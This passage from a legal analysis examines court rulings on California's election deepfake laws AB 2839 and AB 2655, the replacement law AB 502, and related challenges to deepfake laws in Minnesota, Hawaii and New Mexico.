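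Mendez read the law broadly here. He wrote that content only had to appear authentic "in some respect," but the statute required that it appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record. He also did not address Musk's repost, the state's best argument for putting a label on the video.

California could require a smaller label. In 2024, Mendez wrote that narrower labeling rules "could pass constitutional muster." But his 2025 ruling makes it harder to defend requiring labels on satire, because even a small label can give away the joke.

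### Vagueness and severability

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it prohibits. Mendez thought nobody could reliably predict what would harm a candidate's "electoral prospects." A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others.

The state replied that the law punished only people who knowingly spread falsehoods. But the maker of a video can know it is fake without knowing whether it will reduce a candidate's votes. The state further weakened its case at the 2025 hearing, when its lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris parody video. In 2024, the state's lawyers had written that a voter could have thought the video was real.

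Mendez was not entirely consistent either. He wrote in his discussion of satire that the plaintiffs' mock advertisements would violate the law, but in his discussion of vagueness he wrote that the law did not clearly cover or exclude the Harris parody video.

The last issue was whether any part of the law could survive without the rest. California proposed removing only the font-size rule for the satire label. Mendez answered that the label would then single out satire while more harmful fakes went unlabeled. That objection makes sense only if the bans are gone, but the state's proposal would have kept them, so the more harmful fakes would have been illegal. His stronger reason was that the bans discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker.

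EPIC had argued that each of the four bans, on fakes of candidates, elections officials, elected officials and election property, could stand alone. Mendez did not examine them one by one. He also struck down the audio rule he had left in place in 2024, because he now saw it as a rule for particular speakers.

Although the judge found the whole law unconstitutional, his order only bars Bonta and Weber, and people acting with them, from enforcing it against the three plaintiffs. The plaintiffs had asked for an order protecting everyone. AB 2839 relied largely on lawsuits by candidates and voters for enforcement. The order does not directly bind those candidates and voters, but anyone they sued could cite the ruling.

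### Could a narrower law survive?

Civil liberties groups disagreed about AB 2839. EPIC, which had been a plaintiff in two Supreme Court cases over online speech, thought much of the law was constitutional. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the First Amendment Coalition had opposed the bill. Protect Democracy's *Amicus Brief in Support of Neither Party* took no position on whether the law should stand. After the signing, Mind Matters (2024), an AI news and commentary site, drew attention to Kohls's complaint that the law went beyond advertising to all speech about a candidate.

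Legislators could meet some of these objections by limiting the law to paid advertising, letting only injured people sue, dropping the phrase "electoral prospects" and applying the same rules to every speaker. Requiring proof of actual harm would bring the law closer to defamation and fraud, but a court could then do little until the fake had already done harm. Banning flattering fakes as well as damaging ones might fix the viewpoint problem, but it would restrict more speech.

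Redrafting the law would not satisfy people who think the government should not judge truth in politics. California answered that AB 2839 did not require anyone to settle a political argument, because whether a candidate said certain words is a matter of fact. That answer works for a cloned voice but less well for an edited recording. The plaintiffs cited a clip, posted by Harris's campaign, in which JD Vance seemed to accept that Republicans could be anti-union. The clip ended just before he added "but not me, and not Donald Trump." The words were real, but the cut arguably changed their meaning, and a court would have had to decide whether the clip was deceptive.

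Two law professors whose work the plaintiffs cited had similar concerns about laws restricting election speech in general. Richard Hasen warned in 2013 that laws against "deceptive" or "misleading" election speech could discourage legitimate speech because those terms are so elastic. Eugene Volokh argued in 2024 that lies about election campaigns and government officials should be "categorically immune from liability," but that a narrow ban on lies about election procedures might pose fewer problems.

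Mendez cited Volokh's distinction, and even the plaintiffs' lawyers accepted part of it. They wrote that California could "likely" ban a fake robocall from the Governor about a moved voting site if the state could show that voters had relied on the call. Such a law would cover one of Pellerin's three original examples, but not the fake confession about voting machines. EPIC's comparison with impersonation is probably the best argument for banning that confession. Neither the law nor the comparison would cover a fake video of ballots being torn up with no official in it.

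## What has happened since the rulings, and how have other states' laws fared?

Pellerin's main response to the rulings was another bill, AB 502. She and Berman introduced it in February 2025, four months after Mendez blocked most of AB 2839, to rewrite that law. Newsom signed AB 502 on September 19, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB502* page, and it took effect immediately, 45 days before the November election. California therefore again bans deceptive election deepfakes, in the same section of the Elections Code that Mendez had held unconstitutional.

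Pellerin also wanted to keep the 2019 law on fakes of candidates in force in the meantime. A CalMatters transcript shows that, at a hearing she chaired, she recommended a bill that would preserve protections against deceptive campaign media "while these legal challenges are being worked out." The bill was probably Berman's AB 686, which extended the 2019 law's expiration date from January 1, 2027, to 2031. Newsom signed AB 686 on the same day as AB 502, according to LegiScan's *CA AB686* page.

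AB 502 took more than a year to pass. CITED sponsored it, as it had AB 2839, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 502* (2025). The Assembly passed it 75 to 0 in April 2025, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502* (2025) described it as narrowing the existing law. The bill was waiting for a vote of the full Senate when Mendez issued his final ruling. Senators amended it six days after the ruling, and four days later Senator Catherine Blakespear had it set aside. It came back in June 2026 with more amendments. It no longer had unanimous support, and the final votes were 30 to 9 in the Senate and 61 to 17 in the Assembly.

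The politics around it had changed too. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026) covers AB 502 in one line of a list of bills. The list begins with another Pellerin bill, AB 282, which makes it a felony to seize ballots, election records or certified voting equipment before officials certify the results.

### What AB 502 changed

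Most of the changes address objections that Mendez had raised. The biggest change concerns viewpoint. AB 2839 covered fakes that were likely to hurt a candidate or undermine confidence in an election result. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 502*, the new law covers fakes that would be "material" to how people vote, or to public trust in the way an election is run or in its result. It can therefore also apply to fakes that flatter a candidate.

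This could matter a great deal in court, because the finding of viewpoint discrimination let Mendez strike down AB 2839 without weighing its lawful uses against its unlawful ones. A judge who found no viewpoint discrimination in AB 502 would have to weigh them. But the law now covers more speech. The plaintiffs had complained that AB 2839 allowed a fake picture of Trump praying, and AB 502 might prohibit that picture if it looked real and mattered to voters.

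The new test is also somewhat easier to apply. Under AB 502, it makes no difference whether a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders would win or lose the candidate votes, since the video would be important to voters either way. People can still disagree about what is important to voters, and the law does not define "material."

The new wording also fits Pellerin's robocall example better than AB 2839's list of harms did. A fake message from the Governor about a moved polling place could plausibly affect a voter's "electoral decisions" or confidence in the election's "process," a word the old test lacked.

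AB 502 changed the start of the ban from 120 days before an election to 30 days before. For fakes about elections officials and equipment, the ban now ends 38 days after the election instead of 60. For the November 2026 election, that part of the ban began on October 4 and runs until December 11, the state's certification deadline, so it is in force as of December 5.

People who only saw or heard a fake can no longer sue, which addresses Mendez's complaint that almost anyone could act as a censor. The text allows suits by the person depicted, elections officials, and the candidates and committees in the race, although the bill's official summary suggests that only the person depicted can sue. A candidate could still sue over a fake of somebody else without proving an injury. The statute still defines "recipient", though none of its provisions now depend on the term.

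Satire no longer needs a label if a reasonable person would recognize it as satire. California's lawyers had told Mendez that most satire was already safe under AB 2839 for much the same reason, so the change partly puts their argument into law. It should help Kohls, whose Harris video had "parody" in its title and a script no candidate would read. It helps satirists less when some people believe their jokes, as has happened to the plaintiffs.

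A label can still protect borderline satire, and it can now be smaller. On a video, the letters must be at least 4% of the picture's height or width, whichever is less, or about 43 pixels on an ordinary high-definition landscape video. The old label had to match the largest other text on the screen. AB 502 also appears to drop the ban on reposting satire without its label, because the reposting rule now refers only to the labels that candidates must put on fakes of themselves.

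The law still has other weaknesses. It singles out speech about elections, so it would probably have to pass strict scrutiny. It has separate rules for candidates, broadcasters and newspapers, and it doesn't require a plaintiff to prove that the fake deceived a voter or harmed anyone.

The Legislature tried to strengthen the state's case with findings. It found that disinformation in the last weeks before an election "may not be corrected before voters cast their votes," which answers Mendez's preference for counter-speech. It also found that federal and state law already prohibits impersonating candidates and officials, a comparison EPIC had made in support of AB 2839. But Mendez faulted California for lacking evidence that milder remedies would fail, and a legislature's statement that they might fail is weak evidence.

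### Who is protected by the 2025 ruling?

Mendez's final order protects only the three plaintiffs (Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert), and only from enforcement by Bonta, Weber and people acting with them. The 2024 injunction was broader because, according to the district court's docket, it stopped the two officials from enforcing most of the law and did not limit the protection to Kohls.

The likely reason is *Trump v. CASA*, in which the Supreme Court held, two months before the final ruling, that federal judges generally may not issue orders protecting people who are not parties to a case. The result is odd, since the judge ruled against the whole law in 2025 but protected fewer people from it than he had earlier, when he was only predicting how the case would end.

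Other satirists can cite the ruling, but other judges do not have to follow it because it came from a federal district court.

The order has little effect on lawsuits by anyone else. It does stop the Secretary of State, who counts as an elections official, from suing the three plaintiffs under the law. But a losing candidate who sued The Babylon Bee over a fake video would not violate the order, unless the candidate was acting together with Bonta or Weber. The Bee would have to pay lawyers to raise the First Amendment again as a defense.

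The order names AB 2839, but AB 502 has since rewritten the section that AB 2839 created, so it is also unclear whether the order still protects the three plaintiffs. They could argue that it does because much of the section is the same. California could answer that Mendez never considered the new test, the shorter time limits or the exemption for obvious satire. The plaintiffs would probably have to go back to Mendez or file a new suit to settle the question.

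California appears to have accepted its loss on AB 2839 itself. Bonta did not appeal the 2024 injunction, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The state filed an appeal on September 19, 2025, but the issues listed in the challengers' 2026 briefs all concern AB 2655, the companion law on platforms. By then AB 502 offered another way to restore the ban, without defending the old wording.

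### AB 2655 and the appeal

AB 2655 failed for a different reason. It required platforms with at least a million users in California to remove or label deceptive election content, and to respond to users' reports within 36 hours. Candidates, officials and others could ask a court to make a platform comply.

X and the video platform Rumble sued in November 2024, and Mendez combined their cases with Kohls's. The state agreed not to enforce AB 2655 while the case went on. On August 5, 2025, Mendez ruled from the bench that AB 2655 violated Section 230, the federal liability shield for platforms. A spokeswoman for Newsom said the governor's office still considered "common sense labeling requirements" important, according to The Daily Signal's *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos*. AB 2655 also required platforms to remove some content.

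Because Section 230 settled the matter, Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), California then agreed not to enforce the law against any provider of an interactive computer service, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, none of which had sued. The agreement protects far more parties than the order on AB 2839, but it ends if an appeals court throws out the judgment on AB 2655.

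In January 2026, Bonta asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The dispute is mainly over what it means to treat a platform as the publisher of someone else's content, which Section 230 forbids. X Corp. quotes and disputes three of the state's arguments in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026).

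California first argues that AB 2655 does not punish editorial choices because it leaves platforms no discretion, requiring them to remove or label any reported deepfake that meets the definition, whatever their own views. X replies that Section 230 prevents the state from taking that choice away from platforms. It adds that platforms would still have to judge whether a post met the definition, and a court could later decide that they had judged wrongly.

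The state also argues that platforms need not search for deepfakes on their own. X answers that the reporting system is a form of monitoring, and that the law separately requires platforms to find and remove copies of content they have already taken down. Finally, California says that any penalty would come from a platform's failure to obey a statute, not from its decisions as a publisher. X replies that this logic would let a state get around Section 230 simply by passing a law.

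X has the stronger argument, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) that Section 230 protects decisions about whether "to edit, to remove, or to post" other people's content, and AB 2655 dictates those decisions. The number of people the law covers adds to the burden on platforms. Mendez found that at least 866 people counted as candidates in the 2026 election cycle, and that the law might cover hundreds of thousands of elected officials across the country.

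The challengers filed their briefs on March 11, 2026. Outside groups and individuals filed eleven briefs supporting them, according to Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists the case as open, and its latest entry is the March filing.

The Ninth Circuit could easily decide the appeal on Section 230 alone, and that decision would have little bearing on AB 2839, AB 502 or other laws aimed at the people who distribute fakes. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) asks the court to consider the First Amendment too. AB 2655 uses AB 2839's phrase "reasonably likely to harm" a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, so a First Amendment ruling on that phrase would affect any state law with similar wording. Pellerin has already removed the phrase from her own legislation.

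### Minnesota, Hawaii and New Mexico

At least 28 states had laws on election deepfakes by the end of 2025. Most of these laws allow deepfakes only if they are labeled. California's two bans differ from the Minnesota and Hawaii laws most clearly on criminal penalties.

| Law | Ban or label | When it applies | Who may sue | Criminal penalties | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 (2024) | Ban | 120 days before an election, and up to 60 days after | Recipients, candidates, committees, elections officials | None | Exempt only with a label |
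| California, AB 502 (2026) | Ban | 30 days before an election, and up to 38 days after | People depicted, candidates, committees, elections officials | None | Exempt if obvious or labeled |
| Minnesota (2023, amended 2024) | Ban | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and once absentee voting starts before a primary or general election | Government lawyers, people depicted, injured candidates | Usually up to 90 days in jail, and up to five years for a repeat offense | No exemption, but the fake must be realistic enough to convince a reasonable person |
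| Hawaii, Act 191 (2024) | Ban on unlabeled fakes | From early February of an election year through the general election | Officials, people depicted and candidates, among others | Yes, including a felony if the distributor intends violence | No exemption without a label |

Kohls sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on September 27, 2024, ten days after suing California. Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Kohls's work, joined the suit. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino denied them a preliminary injunction, and a federal appeals court upheld the denial later that year.

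The refusal did not depend on whether Minnesota's law was constitutional. Provinzino found that Kohls had no standing because he had not shown that the law threatened him. Because he labeled his videos as parody, a reasonable person would not believe them, so they were not deepfakes under the statute. Franson had a better claim to standing, but she sued 16 months after the law passed, which undercut her argument that she needed urgent protection.

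Kohls got opposite results in the two states with much the same video. Minnesota's definition was close to California's, but California's lawyers had suggested that a voter could have mistaken the Harris parody video for a real recording. In California, any such voter could have sued. Provinzino's reading made Kohls safer from prosecution in Minnesota, but it also meant that he didn't get the injunction he wanted.

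In the same case, the state's expert on the dangers of deepfakes, Stanford professor Jeff Hancock, used AI to help prepare his declaration, which cited articles that did not exist. Provinzino refused to consider the declaration.

X brought its own challenge to the Minnesota law in April 2025. Unlike Kohls, X carries fakes that are not parody, so it is harder to argue that the law does not apply to it. X argued that the law violates the First Amendment and Section 230, and that fear of prosecution would push platforms to remove lawful posts.

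On January 30, 2026, a federal judge ruled on the merits in *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* and struck down Hawaii's law, Act 191. Alliance Defending Freedom, which also represented the Bee in that case, cited the decision and Mendez's ruling on AB 2839 in its Ninth Circuit brief less than six weeks later. Hawaii is also in the Ninth Circuit, so the same appeals court would hear any appeal.

The Hawaii decision struck down Act 191 even though the law let anyone distribute a fake with a disclaimer, an option that AB 2839 limited to satirists, news media and candidates depicting themselves. This suggests that allowing labeled fakes may not be enough to save a state's law. But Act 191 also had criminal penalties and covered about nine months of every election year, so a milder labeling law might do better.

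New Mexico's 2024 law may be the next to be tested in court. It requires disclaimers on deceptive AI-made political advertisements and makes it a crime to distribute unlabeled fakes in order to mislead voters. Opponents sued in August 2026.

Labeling rules for campaigns are easier to defend in court. California's AB 2355, for example, is a 2024 law that requires political committees to disclose AI use in their advertisements. The state's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, enforces it and can ask a court to order compliance, according to the Governor of California (2024). Kohls did not challenge it. AB 502 treats it as current law by letting candidates who publish fakes of themselves use its disclosure in place of AB 502's own label. Committees already have to state who paid for their advertisements, and courts usually judge such disclosure rules more leniently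 than bans. But a rule for committees would not have applied to Kohls, who made the Harris parody video on his own.
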